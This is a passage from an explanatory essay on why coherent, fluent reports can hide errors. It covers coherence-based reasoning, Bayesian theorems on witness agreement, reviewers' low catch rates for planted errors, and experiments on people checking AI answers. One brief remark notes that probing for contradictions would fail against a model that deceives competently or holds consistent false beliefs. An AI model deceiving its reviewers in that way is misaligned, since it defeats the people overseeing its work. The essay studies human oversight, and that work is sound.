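In the story model, the evidence shapes the story. According to research on *coherence-based reasoning*, an emerging conclusion also changes how people see the evidence. Supporting evidence comes to seem stronger and conflicting evidence weaker, until everything fits. This process is largely automatic, so people mainly notice the resulting feeling that one reading of the case is clearly right.

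In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) measured how far people's ratings of evidence move towards their own verdict, using a case about an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. Participants first judged the same kinds of evidence in everyday situations unrelated to crime. For example, they rated how strongly a confident eyewitness's report suggested that a certain person had brought flowers for a colleague. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the evidence again. In two experiments, with 221 and 332 participants, the ratings moved towards the participant's own verdict by an average of 4% and 5% of the scale, respectively.

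That shift is small, about half a point on an 11-point scale, and it doesn't prove that the verdict changed the ratings. People who saw the evidence differently for some other reason would also have reached different verdicts. Still, participants' overall judgment was poor. In the first experiment, Engel and colleagues designed the evidence so that a correct calculation put the probability of guilt above 99.9%, but the average estimates were only about 52% to 64%.

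The evidence that came last had more influence, although this theory might lead one to expect people to bend later evidence to fit their first impression. In the second experiment, some participants gave a provisional verdict halfway through. About 60% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards guilt, compared with 12% of those who had seen only evidence in the defendant's favour. By the end, the first group estimated the probability of guilt at 53% and the second at 64%. People can evidently move away from an early impression when strong contrary evidence follows, but a coherent report with a hidden error may contain no such evidence.

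### From mock jurors to expert reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers, and many could not go back to earlier evidence. An expert reviewing a report can compare page 22 with page 4, look up a figure and draw on knowledge of the field. Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges work through two of their mock trials. The judges built stories too, but they looked for evidence on the points that would decide the verdict, and they spent much more time than jurors on credibility and the strength of inferences. Four judges are a very small sample, but the difference suggests that training can teach people to check some of what jurors neglect.

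Expertise did not reliably protect people from the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians which symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung was likely to have. Many ranked partial paralysis together with shortness of breath above partial paralysis alone, and across five such problems the average error rate was 91%. At a conference for professional forecasters, one group put the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

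Training in statistics helped when people saw both options side by side and the relation between them was obvious. On one version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates without that training. When people saw only one of the two options, even doctoral students in decision science did no better than beginners. A reviewer who receives a single finished report is in this second situation, with no plainer version to compare it with.

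Giving reviewers a list of criteria may not be enough either. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes 20 students who thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. The judge's instructions listed the points they had to consider. Fifteen relied mainly on a story of what had happened, and only one fully considered every point.

A trial also has a defence to offer jurors another account of the evidence. A reviewer with one report has no rival account unless they think of one, and people differ in how readily they do so. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994) describes some jurors who build several accounts and test them against the evidence, and others who build one and ignore whatever does not fit. The second group chose more extreme verdicts and were very certain of them.

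Hastie believes that causal accounts also guide decisions in medicine, engineering and finance, but the experiments on the story model are almost entirely about legal trials. The model probably applies best to documents that explain why something happened or what will happen next, such as an accident investigation or a market report. A mathematical proof has no motives or sequence of events, so a reader who trusts one too easily may do so for other reasons.

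## When coherence is evidence of truth

People are sometimes right to trust a coherent account. If two strangers describe an accident in the same way, that is a good reason to believe them. Philosophers have used probability theory to work out when such agreement is evidence and how strong it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, much of this work goes back to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 considered several rather unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. Lewis argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable, even though one such witness proves little. If the witnesses were all saying something false, they would be very unlikely to agree, because there are so many false stories they could have told.

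### Independent and partly reliable witnesses

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely at the start. Each witness knows the right answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. If answer A is right, a witness reports it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If A is wrong, a witness reports it only by guessing it, with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that A is right after *n* independent witnesses have reported it:

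(0.1 × 0.37ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.37ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.07ⁿ)

- One report: 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.063) = 37%
- Two reports: 0.01369 / (0.01369 + 0.00441) = 76%
- Three reports: 0.00507 / (0.00507 + 0.00031) = 94%

If the second and third witnesses repeat what the first one said, they will report A whether or not it is true, so their reports add no information and the probability of A stays at 37%. The listener hears the same three statements whether the witnesses copy or answer independently. Even partial copying weakens the evidence a lot. If the second and third witnesses each have a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise answer for themselves, three matching reports make A only 49% likely.

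Independence here means that each report depends only on the fact it is about. Once we know whether a witness's claim is true, hearing the other witnesses doesn't help us predict what that witness will say. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe a murder case with three reports: the killer wore a butler's jacket, the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but that is little evidence of its truth if the witnesses agreed on it beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it.

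The witnesses must also have some chance of knowing the answer. If that chance were zero, each would report A with probability 0.1 whether or not A was right, and any number of matching reports would leave the probability of A at 10%. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent witnesses need no credibility of their own, because enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only explanation. In 1997 Michael Huemer proved that this is false under the definition of independence given above.

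Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, defends a version of BonJour's idea with a family story. Poston saw an odd shadow in a toddler's bedroom, later heard the toddler say something like "snake", and a few days later heard an older child say it too. Each event seemed to mean nothing on its own, since the children often pretended to see animals, but together they prompted a search, which turned up a snake. Poston argues that coherence can make a person realise that earlier reports were evidence.

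One objection is that each event should already have made a snake slightly more likely. Poston replies that a rational person may start out certain that such reports mean nothing and later drop that assumption. Standard Bayesian updating can never revise a certainty, so this reply needs a different updating rule. The reply may well describe how people think, but it doesn't make copied reports informative.

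### What the impossibility results prove

The example might suggest that more coherent reports are generally more likely to be true. Philosophers call a measure of coherence *truth-conducive* if, whenever one set of reported claims scores higher on it than another, the claims in the higher-scoring set are more likely to all be true, given that witnesses have reported them and other things being equal.

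The words "given that witnesses have reported them" matter because each new report is also new evidence. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly, and adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes them fit. On the same evidence, all three claims can never be more probable than the first two alone, which seems to show that a set of claims can become more coherent without becoming more probable. But a witness's report of the third claim can make all three together more probable than the first two were before that report.

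In 2003 Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence is truth-conducive, even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable. Erik Olsson published a different proof in 2005. Both proofs cover every measure that depends only on how probable the claims are, separately and together.

Olsson's theorem concerns two independent witnesses who report the same claim. Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, list its other assumptions:

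- Each witness either always tells the truth or answers at random.
- A random witness makes the report with the same probability that the claim had at the start, like someone picking one of ten equally likely suspects from a line-up.
- A witness's reliability does not depend on whether the claim is true, and both witnesses have the same chance of being reliable.
- At the start, neither the claim nor a witness's reliability is certain or impossible.

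To keep other things equal, Olsson compares only cases in which the witnesses have the same chance of being reliable. The theorem is that no *informative* measure is truth-conducive under these assumptions. An informative measure scores agreement on some claims higher than on others.

The worked example meets all these assumptions, so it can show what goes wrong. The table gives the probability that an answer is right after two witnesses agree on it.

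| Chance that each witness knows | Two possible answers | Ten possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 97% |

Agreement on one answer out of ten is more striking than agreement on one out of two, but that answer was also less likely to begin with. Which of these matters more depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if they were unrelated. It scores agreement at 10 when there are ten possible answers and at 2 when there are two. When each witness has a 0.2 chance of knowing the answer, the ten-answer case gets the higher score, but its agreed answer is less likely to be true. A measure that ranked the two cases the other way round would fail when that chance is 0.6, because the agreed answer is then more likely to be true in the ten-answer case.

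Another measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives every case of full agreement a score of 1, so Olsson's theorem does not apply to it. But Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, had already found a problem with it. In one case, two people say a die landed on one. In another, 99 people say so and one more says it landed on one or two. The larger group gets a lower score because its members don't fully agree, but it is more convincing.

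Bovens and Hartmann keep more things equal. They compare sets whose claims have the same initial probability of all being true, and they show that the ranking can still flip. Their formula for three reports is

*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³)

Here *a*₀ is the initial probability that none of the claims is false, *a*₁ that exactly one is, and so on. The reliability of the sources enters through *x*, the probability that a source reports a claim if it is false divided by the probability that it reports the claim if it is true. Invented figures for two stories show the flip:

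| | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 10% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 50% |
| All three false | 80% | 40% |
| All true, after reports from good sources (*x* = 0.1) | 90% | 95% |
| All true, after reports from poor sources (*x* = 0.5) | 40% | 36% |

Story 1 can be wrong because of a single false report, while Story 2 can be wrong only if at least two reports are false. Good sources rarely make even one false report, and much more rarely two, so with good sources Story 2 is more likely to be true. With poor sources, Story 1 is more likely to be true. Before the reports came in, it was very likely to be false in every part, but that would have taken three false reports, and with poor sources this matters more than the risk of a single false one. No ranking of the two stories by coherence can therefore be right for both kinds of source.

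Both theorems rule out a score that readers could calculate from the claims alone and that would always rank the more probable set higher, but coherence can still be evidence of truth. In Olsson's setting above, agreement raised the probability of the answer in every case, from 50% to at least 69% and from 10% to at least 58%.

### Replies to the impossibility results

Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, argue that Bovens and Hartmann refute more than a defender of coherence needs to claim. Bovens and Hartmann's target includes the idea that equally coherent sets are equally probable. A defender could give that up and call Stories 1 and 2 equally coherent. But Meijs and Douven also give a case where calling the two sets equally coherent seems wrong. Three claims about a bird that support each other are clearly more coherent than three unrelated claims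 about a chair, electrons and the day of the week, but with some levels of reliability the bird claims are less likely to be true.

Meijs and Douven therefore also suggest redefining "other things being equal" so that each claim has the same initial probability as its counterpart in the other set. This would rule out both comparisons above, because an answer starts at 50% in one column of Olsson's case and 10% in the other, and the claims start at an average of 17% in Story 1 and 27% in Story 2. Huemer, who no longer thinks that probability theory refutes coherentism, makes the same proposal in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) and points out that the theorem then no longer follows. Schupbach, in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* (2007), also finds plausible conditions that avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result.

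Olsson objects that a fair comparison shouldn't hold the probability of the claims fixed, because that probability can't vary independently of coherence. Meijs and Douven answer that some restriction is harmless as long as coherence can still vary widely. Schubert worries instead that conditions strong enough to rescue the rule would make it trivial. The dispute is unresolved, but the revised rule would be of limited use to a reviewer anyway, because two real reports rarely make claims that were equally likely to begin with.

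A looser connection between coherence and truth may be enough for practical purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere found that the more coherent set was usually the more probable one, for almost every established measure of coherence. Hartmann and Trpin (2023) argue in *Why Coherence Matters* that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is lacking. They too assume that the information comes from independent, partly reliable sources.

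### What agreement reveals about the sources

Some philosophers think coherence is mainly evidence about whether the sources are reliable. Gregory Wheeler recommends this focus on reliability and also questions the independence assumption behind the impossibility results. In the worked example, the probability that a particular witness knew the answer rises from 30% after one report to 61% after a second witness agrees and 76% after a third does.

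Coherence can be evidence that witnesses are reliable even in some cases where it fails as evidence of truth. When the chance of knowing the answer is 0.2, agreement on one of ten answers raises the probability that a witness is reliable to 41%, compared with 23% for agreement on one of two. When the chance is 0.6, the figures are 91% and 71%. In both cases, agreement is stronger evidence of reliability when there are more possible answers. But Schubert has proved that no measure of coherence always tracks reliability when the witnesses say different things.

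Schubert and Olsson also consider the case where one witness gives all the reports and is either reliable throughout or unreliable throughout. They prove that Shogenji's measure tracks reliability here, which seems promising for a document with a single author. Suppose one witness answers the same ten-option question twice, and either knows the answer or guesses afresh each time. A witness who knows gives answer A twice with probability 0.1, and one who guesses does so with probability 0.01. If the probability that the witness knows starts at 30%, matching answers raise it to 81%.

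The result holds only if the guesser guesses afresh each time. A guesser who remembers the first answer and repeats it will always match, so the probability stays at 30%. Even with a single witness, the separate reports must not influence each other.

### One document by one author

A report's author writes its passages to fit each other, and Lewis saw that coherence proves nothing in such a case. A good novel may be more coherent than real life. Olsson recounts that Lewis compared this kind of coherence to a novelist's invention and dismissed the idea that unreliable reporters would serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement".

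Huemer uses a similar point against the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports claim. Two people who independently assert A support each other, but one person who asserts A twice adds no support by repeating it, even though the claims are identical. On Huemer's test, a second statement adds support only if, once the first has been made, the second is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

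The third cargo-bike report fails this test. A language model produces each part of a text with the earlier parts as input, so once page 4 gives sales as 160,000, page 22 will give the same number whether or not it is right. The growth rate and the revenue forecast follow from that figure, so they don't confirm it independently, and the whole report counts as only one source.

Coherence within a document can still be evidence of truth if some passages rest on separate information that the author did not adjust. If the report also included battery imports from customs records and dealers' stock from a survey, a false sales figure would probably conflict with them. Agreement between the three would then support the figure. But the retailer would need to check outside the report that the records and the survey exist, that the report quotes them accurately, and that the system did not leave out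 other sources that conflicted with them. A second report from the same AI system is not necessarily independent evidence, since the two may share errors.

### Coherence as a cue in Bayes' rule

A reviewer can also treat the coherence of a whole report as a single cue and compare how often correct and flawed reports are coherent. This does not require the passages to be independent, because it relies on how coherence and correctness go together across many reports. Someone with patchy knowledge may be unable to write a coherent report on a difficult subject, so coherence can indicate competence even when the author has made every passage fit the others.

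Suppose 70% of the reports from some source are correct, and that 90% of the correct reports and 45% of the flawed ones are coherent. These figures, and the others in this example, are invented. A correct report cannot contradict itself, but it can be incoherent in another way, for example by leaving gaps between its parts. The probability that a coherent report is correct is then

(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.45) = 0.82

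Now suppose better writing tools raise these shares to 99% of correct reports and 95% of flawed ones:

(0.70 × 0.99) / (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.71

Coherence is now almost useless to the reviewer as a sign that a report is correct. The value of a cue depends on its *likelihood ratio*, the share of correct reports that have the feature divided by the share of flawed ones that do, and a cue with a ratio of 1 is worthless. Coherence has become more common among correct reports, but it has increased proportionally more among flawed ones, so its ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.04.

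The table shows the same change for 1,000 reports.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and correct | 630 | 693 |
| Coherent but flawed | 135 | 285 |
| Incoherent but correct | 70 | 7 |
| Incoherent and flawed | 165 | 15 |

Incoherence is about as good a sign of error as before. About 30% of incoherent reports were correct under the old conditions, and 32% are correct under the new ones. But incoherent reports are now rare. A reviewer who rejected all of them would have caught 165 of the 300 flawed reports under the old conditions and would catch 15 under the new ones.

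The number of flawed reports did not change in this example, but it could, depending on how the reports became coherent. Suppose an editing program fills every gap and removes every contradiction in the original 1,000 reports. If it picks one of two conflicting figures without checking a source, all 1,000 reports become coherent but only about 700 are correct. If it looks up the right figure each time, and the contradictions were the only errors in those 165 flawed reports, 865 are correct. Every report is coherent in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a single report which kind of editing it went through.

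A reader also can't estimate the shares in Bayes' rule from a single report, because one report doesn't show how many flawed reports are equally coherent. Somebody has to check a sample of reports against something other than the text and count how many of the flawed ones read as well as the correct ones. The sample has to be recent, because a new model or training method can change the shares.

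## What people miss when they review long work

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Now suppose a reviewer catches and corrects 30% of the errors. Each claim then has a 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 chance of still being wrong, so the chance that no error remains is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or 50%. The table gives this chance for other report lengths and other reviewers.

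| Claims | No review | 30% of errors caught | 60% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 87% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 12% | 30% | 74% |

A 30-page market report could easily contain 300 claims. If 99% of them are right, three are wrong, and a reviewer who catches 30% of errors will miss about two of those three.

Finding no errors is also weak evidence that a report has none when such a reviewer checks it. The reviewer will find no errors in 74% of the 100-claim reports, but only 49% of those are error-free, compared with 37% of all the reports.

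Errors in real reports are often linked. One wrong figure can make many later claims wrong, as in the third cargo-bike report. For the same error rate per claim, more reports are entirely right when errors cluster, but each flawed report contains more wrong claims. A cluster also gives the reviewer several chances to notice that something is wrong, unless the wrong claims all agree.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

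The 30% comes from experiments with peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers deliberately put errors into papers, so they knew what there was to find. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented, on average, on two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. It made no difference whether reviewers knew who the authors were or had to sign their reports.

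Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 (29%), 2.71 (30%) and 3.0 (33%) of the nine major errors in the three papers. Some reviewers were trained after the first paper, face to face or with a self-study package, but the training had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

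These figures include only the errors reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not bother to list the rest. But that would mostly affect reviewers who rejected the paper, and those who did not reject it found even fewer errors. The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, which means the trial did not assign patients to treatments by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't, so most of the reviewers who would have let these papers through had apparently missed a basic flaw.

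They had not rushed, either. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis that includes this trial, reviewers who had received training spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper, and those who hadn't spent 109.

A second reviewer helps less than one might hope, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. Two people who each catch 30% of errors would catch 51% between them if what one caught were independent of what the other caught. But in all three papers, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error.

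Giving reviewers a checklist seems to help more. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online checklist to judge whether manuscripts reported nine aspects of the trial properly. They classified 6.39 of the nine correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. Poor reporting often leaves something out, and a reviewer with a checklist knows what should be there.

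Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so it also helps to look at published work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI program to check 60 published AI papers. The program flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people examined all of them and confirmed 263, or 4.4 per paper. Most were minor, but they considered 86 substantive. In a separate test, the program found only 60% of planted mistakes, so it probably missed some in the published papers too.

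Peer reviewers also miss errors they could check for in a minute. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably made up.

Reviewers may catch fewer than 30% of the errors in a mostly accurate report. The *BMJ* papers contained at least eight planted errors each, while a report with 100 claims, each 99% likely to be correct, contains one error on average. Naito cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them. As AI systems improve and make fewer errors, reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of those that remain.

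### Errors in professional documents

Reviewers of ordinary professional documents don't seem to do better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they did about as well on omissions as on false statements. AI reviewers seem to find omissions harder. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers. Individual AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of them, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions.

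Such errors are hard to catch partly because a false sentence often reads exactly like a true one. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) lists mistakes that experts found in AI drafts of documents for regulators. One draft confused 7 hours with 11 hours for the onset of an effect, and another confused an increase with a decrease. Either version reads well, so the reviewer has to check the study data. The experts also found that the drafts left out details such as the number of subjects per group, which is a more visible problem.

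For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), researchers changed the identity on 47 genuine documents and combined them into three loan applications. Three experienced loan professionals each reviewed one application without knowing about the changes. They raised no well-founded concern about most of the files. The well-founded concerns came from comparing details for consistency, and none came from visible signs of editing.

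The researchers had knowingly left inconsistencies in the documents, so such comparisons could reveal them. Three reviewers are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but the result suggests that experienced people depend heavily on inconsistencies when they have only the documents. If a forger had removed the inconsistencies, these reviewers would have had very little evidence to work with.

Human review can work well. *For the record*, an overview of speech technology in healthcare, cites a result in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewing these notes is probably easier than reviewing a market report, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a reviewer who has the recording or was in the room can compare the note with what people said.

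### Consulting a model that is usually right

Most of these reviewers knew the field they were judging, but Recchia and colleagues studied people who did not and who had to decide whether to believe an AI model that knew more than they did. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed on their own and got 55% right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

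Each participant received three questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand and one that it had answered wrongly. After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers.

Participants made mistakes in both directions, which the overall figure doesn't show. When the model's original answer was wrong, they ended up with the right answer 72 times out of 192. To reach 71% overall, they must have given the wrong answer about 100 of the 576 times the model's original answer was right. Their scepticism helped to some extent, but they applied it to too many correct answers.

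Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out how people had succeeded. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, participants questioned the model in different ways to work out the answer, got it to contradict itself, or did both. The other 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses.

Looking for contradictions is a sensible strategy, but Recchia and colleagues expect it to fail against a model that deceives competently or has consistent false beliefs. It would also fail on the third cargo-bike report, because the system's answers to the retailer's questions would all fit the false sales figure.

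Half of the participants had read an argument for each answer before they talked to the model. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, compared with 69% for the others), but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, so it is exploratory. The prospect of a £6 bonus made no difference.

Seven minutes without other sources may be too little for a serious review, but the second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in Britain $17.50 per question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The topics were similar, and each question again had two possible answers. Participants stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer, and stated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final judgment. GPT-4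 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants again knew that it was usually but not always right.

After their research, participants were 74% accurate, or 73% if they had also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. Roughly 1,700 hours of research produced no better results than accepting every answer would have. Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even in the part of the study that offered $15 for each correct judgment.

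Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, but less for wrong ones, so the research did contain some information. If people had weighed that information correctly, their confidence in wrong answers would have fallen on average.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the claims in GPT-4's answer. One question shows why that is a mistake. It asks which of two Lojban sentences correctly translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two differ in a single word. GPT-4's answer goes through the sentence piece by piece. A participant who looks up the words the two sentences share and finds that GPT-4 translated them correctly has learned nothing about which sentence is right. A reviewer of a long report can make the same mistake by checking ten easy facts and then trusting a conclusion that may depend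 on a fact they didn't check.

Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. Their average accuracy was also 73%, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have pulled both strong and weak researchers towards its level of accuracy, although ten people are too few to be sure.

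Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may contradict themselves less often. Participants also knew that one of two given answers was right, whereas someone reviewing a report doesn't know where the errors are or whether there are any. Some deference was also reasonable, because someone who cannot check a source that is right 75% of the time should accept its answers with 75% confidence.

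An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging, since people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They think participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. If so, the benefit came from questions that people could answer and the model couldn't, and it will shrink as models become able to answer more of them.

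### Longer explanations and contradictory ones

Other experiments changed the text that people read. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating how often the right one got the higher estimate. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

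People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had about 115 words and short ones had 34. The shortest version had 9 words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version.

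The wording had a strong effect at every length. People were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". In this experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the two happened to match, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone can therefore be a valid cue, but only if it matches the model's actual chance of being right.

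In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without seeing its explanations of its earlier answers and then with them. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, came closer to testing coherence. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions and answers from an invented AI system that was right half the time. When the answers cited no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people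 get wrong.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, or about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and with 83.3% when it did not.

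This is evidence that incoherence makes people less likely to believe a wrong answer, but not that incoherence alone does it. Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. All three contradictory explanations also contained the facts needed for the right answer, so readers had the solution as well as a warning sign. For example, anyone who compares 213 million with 430 million can see that Brazil has about half of the population.

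The 69.7% is also remarkable because most people agreed with explanations that contradicted themselves in fewer than 180 words. Kim and colleagues point out that a contradiction may have little or no effect if the text is long, complex or technical enough to hide it. A tired reader might well miss the conflicting figures in the second cargo-bike report, which are 18 pages apart.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

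The participants in those experiments were not experts in the questions they judged, and the texts were short. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, studied how well experts judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. In their previous study, experts had rated ideas for research on language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, spending an average of 103 hours, and wrote a short paper. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

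The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, on paper | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after execution | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall, on paper | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after execution | 3.97 | 3.41 |

On average, the experts had predicted the effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly but overrated the AI ideas by nearly two points. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Poor execution probably doesn't explain the difference, because reviewers scored both groups nearly the same on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

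It is less clear whether the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ideas. The difference is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not if each idea counts once. The second calculation is safer because reviews of the same idea are not independent.

The raters did not know which ideas came from an AI system, so deference to AI can't explain the high scores on paper. Something in the proposals must have impressed them. It could have been coherence or polish, but also an ambitious plan or an unusual combination of methods that turned out not to work. A failed idea also differs from a false statement because nobody could have looked up the result beforehand, as the retailer could with the sales figure.

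### Which explanation fits

People may accept flawed work because it is coherent, long or confident in tone, because they defer to AI, or because they lack time. These causes usually occur together, since an AI-written report is typically long, confident and coherent, and its reviewer is typically busy.

Deference to AI probably contributed in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, where participants knew the model's track record. It played no part at the *BMJ*, where reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in ordinary medical papers. A reputation for being right probably matters more than the AI label itself, since Naito cites experiments in which labelling a text as AI-generated made people think it less accurate, whether or not it was true.

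The evidence on whether spending more time improves review is mixed. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent on their judgments had almost no correlation with their accuracy (*r* = 0.099). Extra time could still help, since people may spend longer on harder claims. Better evidence comes from patent offices. According to Naito, when a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

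How people use their time also matters. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any of the sources provided with the answers. When an answer with sources was wrong, participants were right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. But patent examiners and people who click on links both look at something outside the document. The freelancers did too, with little success, perhaps because they had already read GPT-4's answer and were looking for support for it.

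The experimental evidence is clearest for length and tone, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately varied both. But their long explanations gave more reasons too, and the longest were about a third of a page. In a real report, length also creates more chances for error, because each additional claim could be wrong.

None of these experiments on AI-written work varies coherence alone. Pennington and Hastie's mock trials came close, because everyone heard the same 100 sentences and only the order changed. But those trials had no known right verdict, so they show that an easily followed story persuades people, but not that it makes them miss errors.

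The cargo-bike report could be used to test this directly. One group of reviewers would get a version that gives annual sales as 160,000 throughout, and the other would get one that gives 160,000 on page 4 and 140,000 on page 22. Both figures are wrong, so the contradiction would alert readers to an error without revealing the correct figure. Everything else would stay the same, including the report's length and tone, what reviewers know about the author, and how long they have to review it. The researchers would count how many reviewers in each group look up the association's figure of 60,000 and how many approve the report without doing so.

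## How AI judges score fluent reports with hidden flaws

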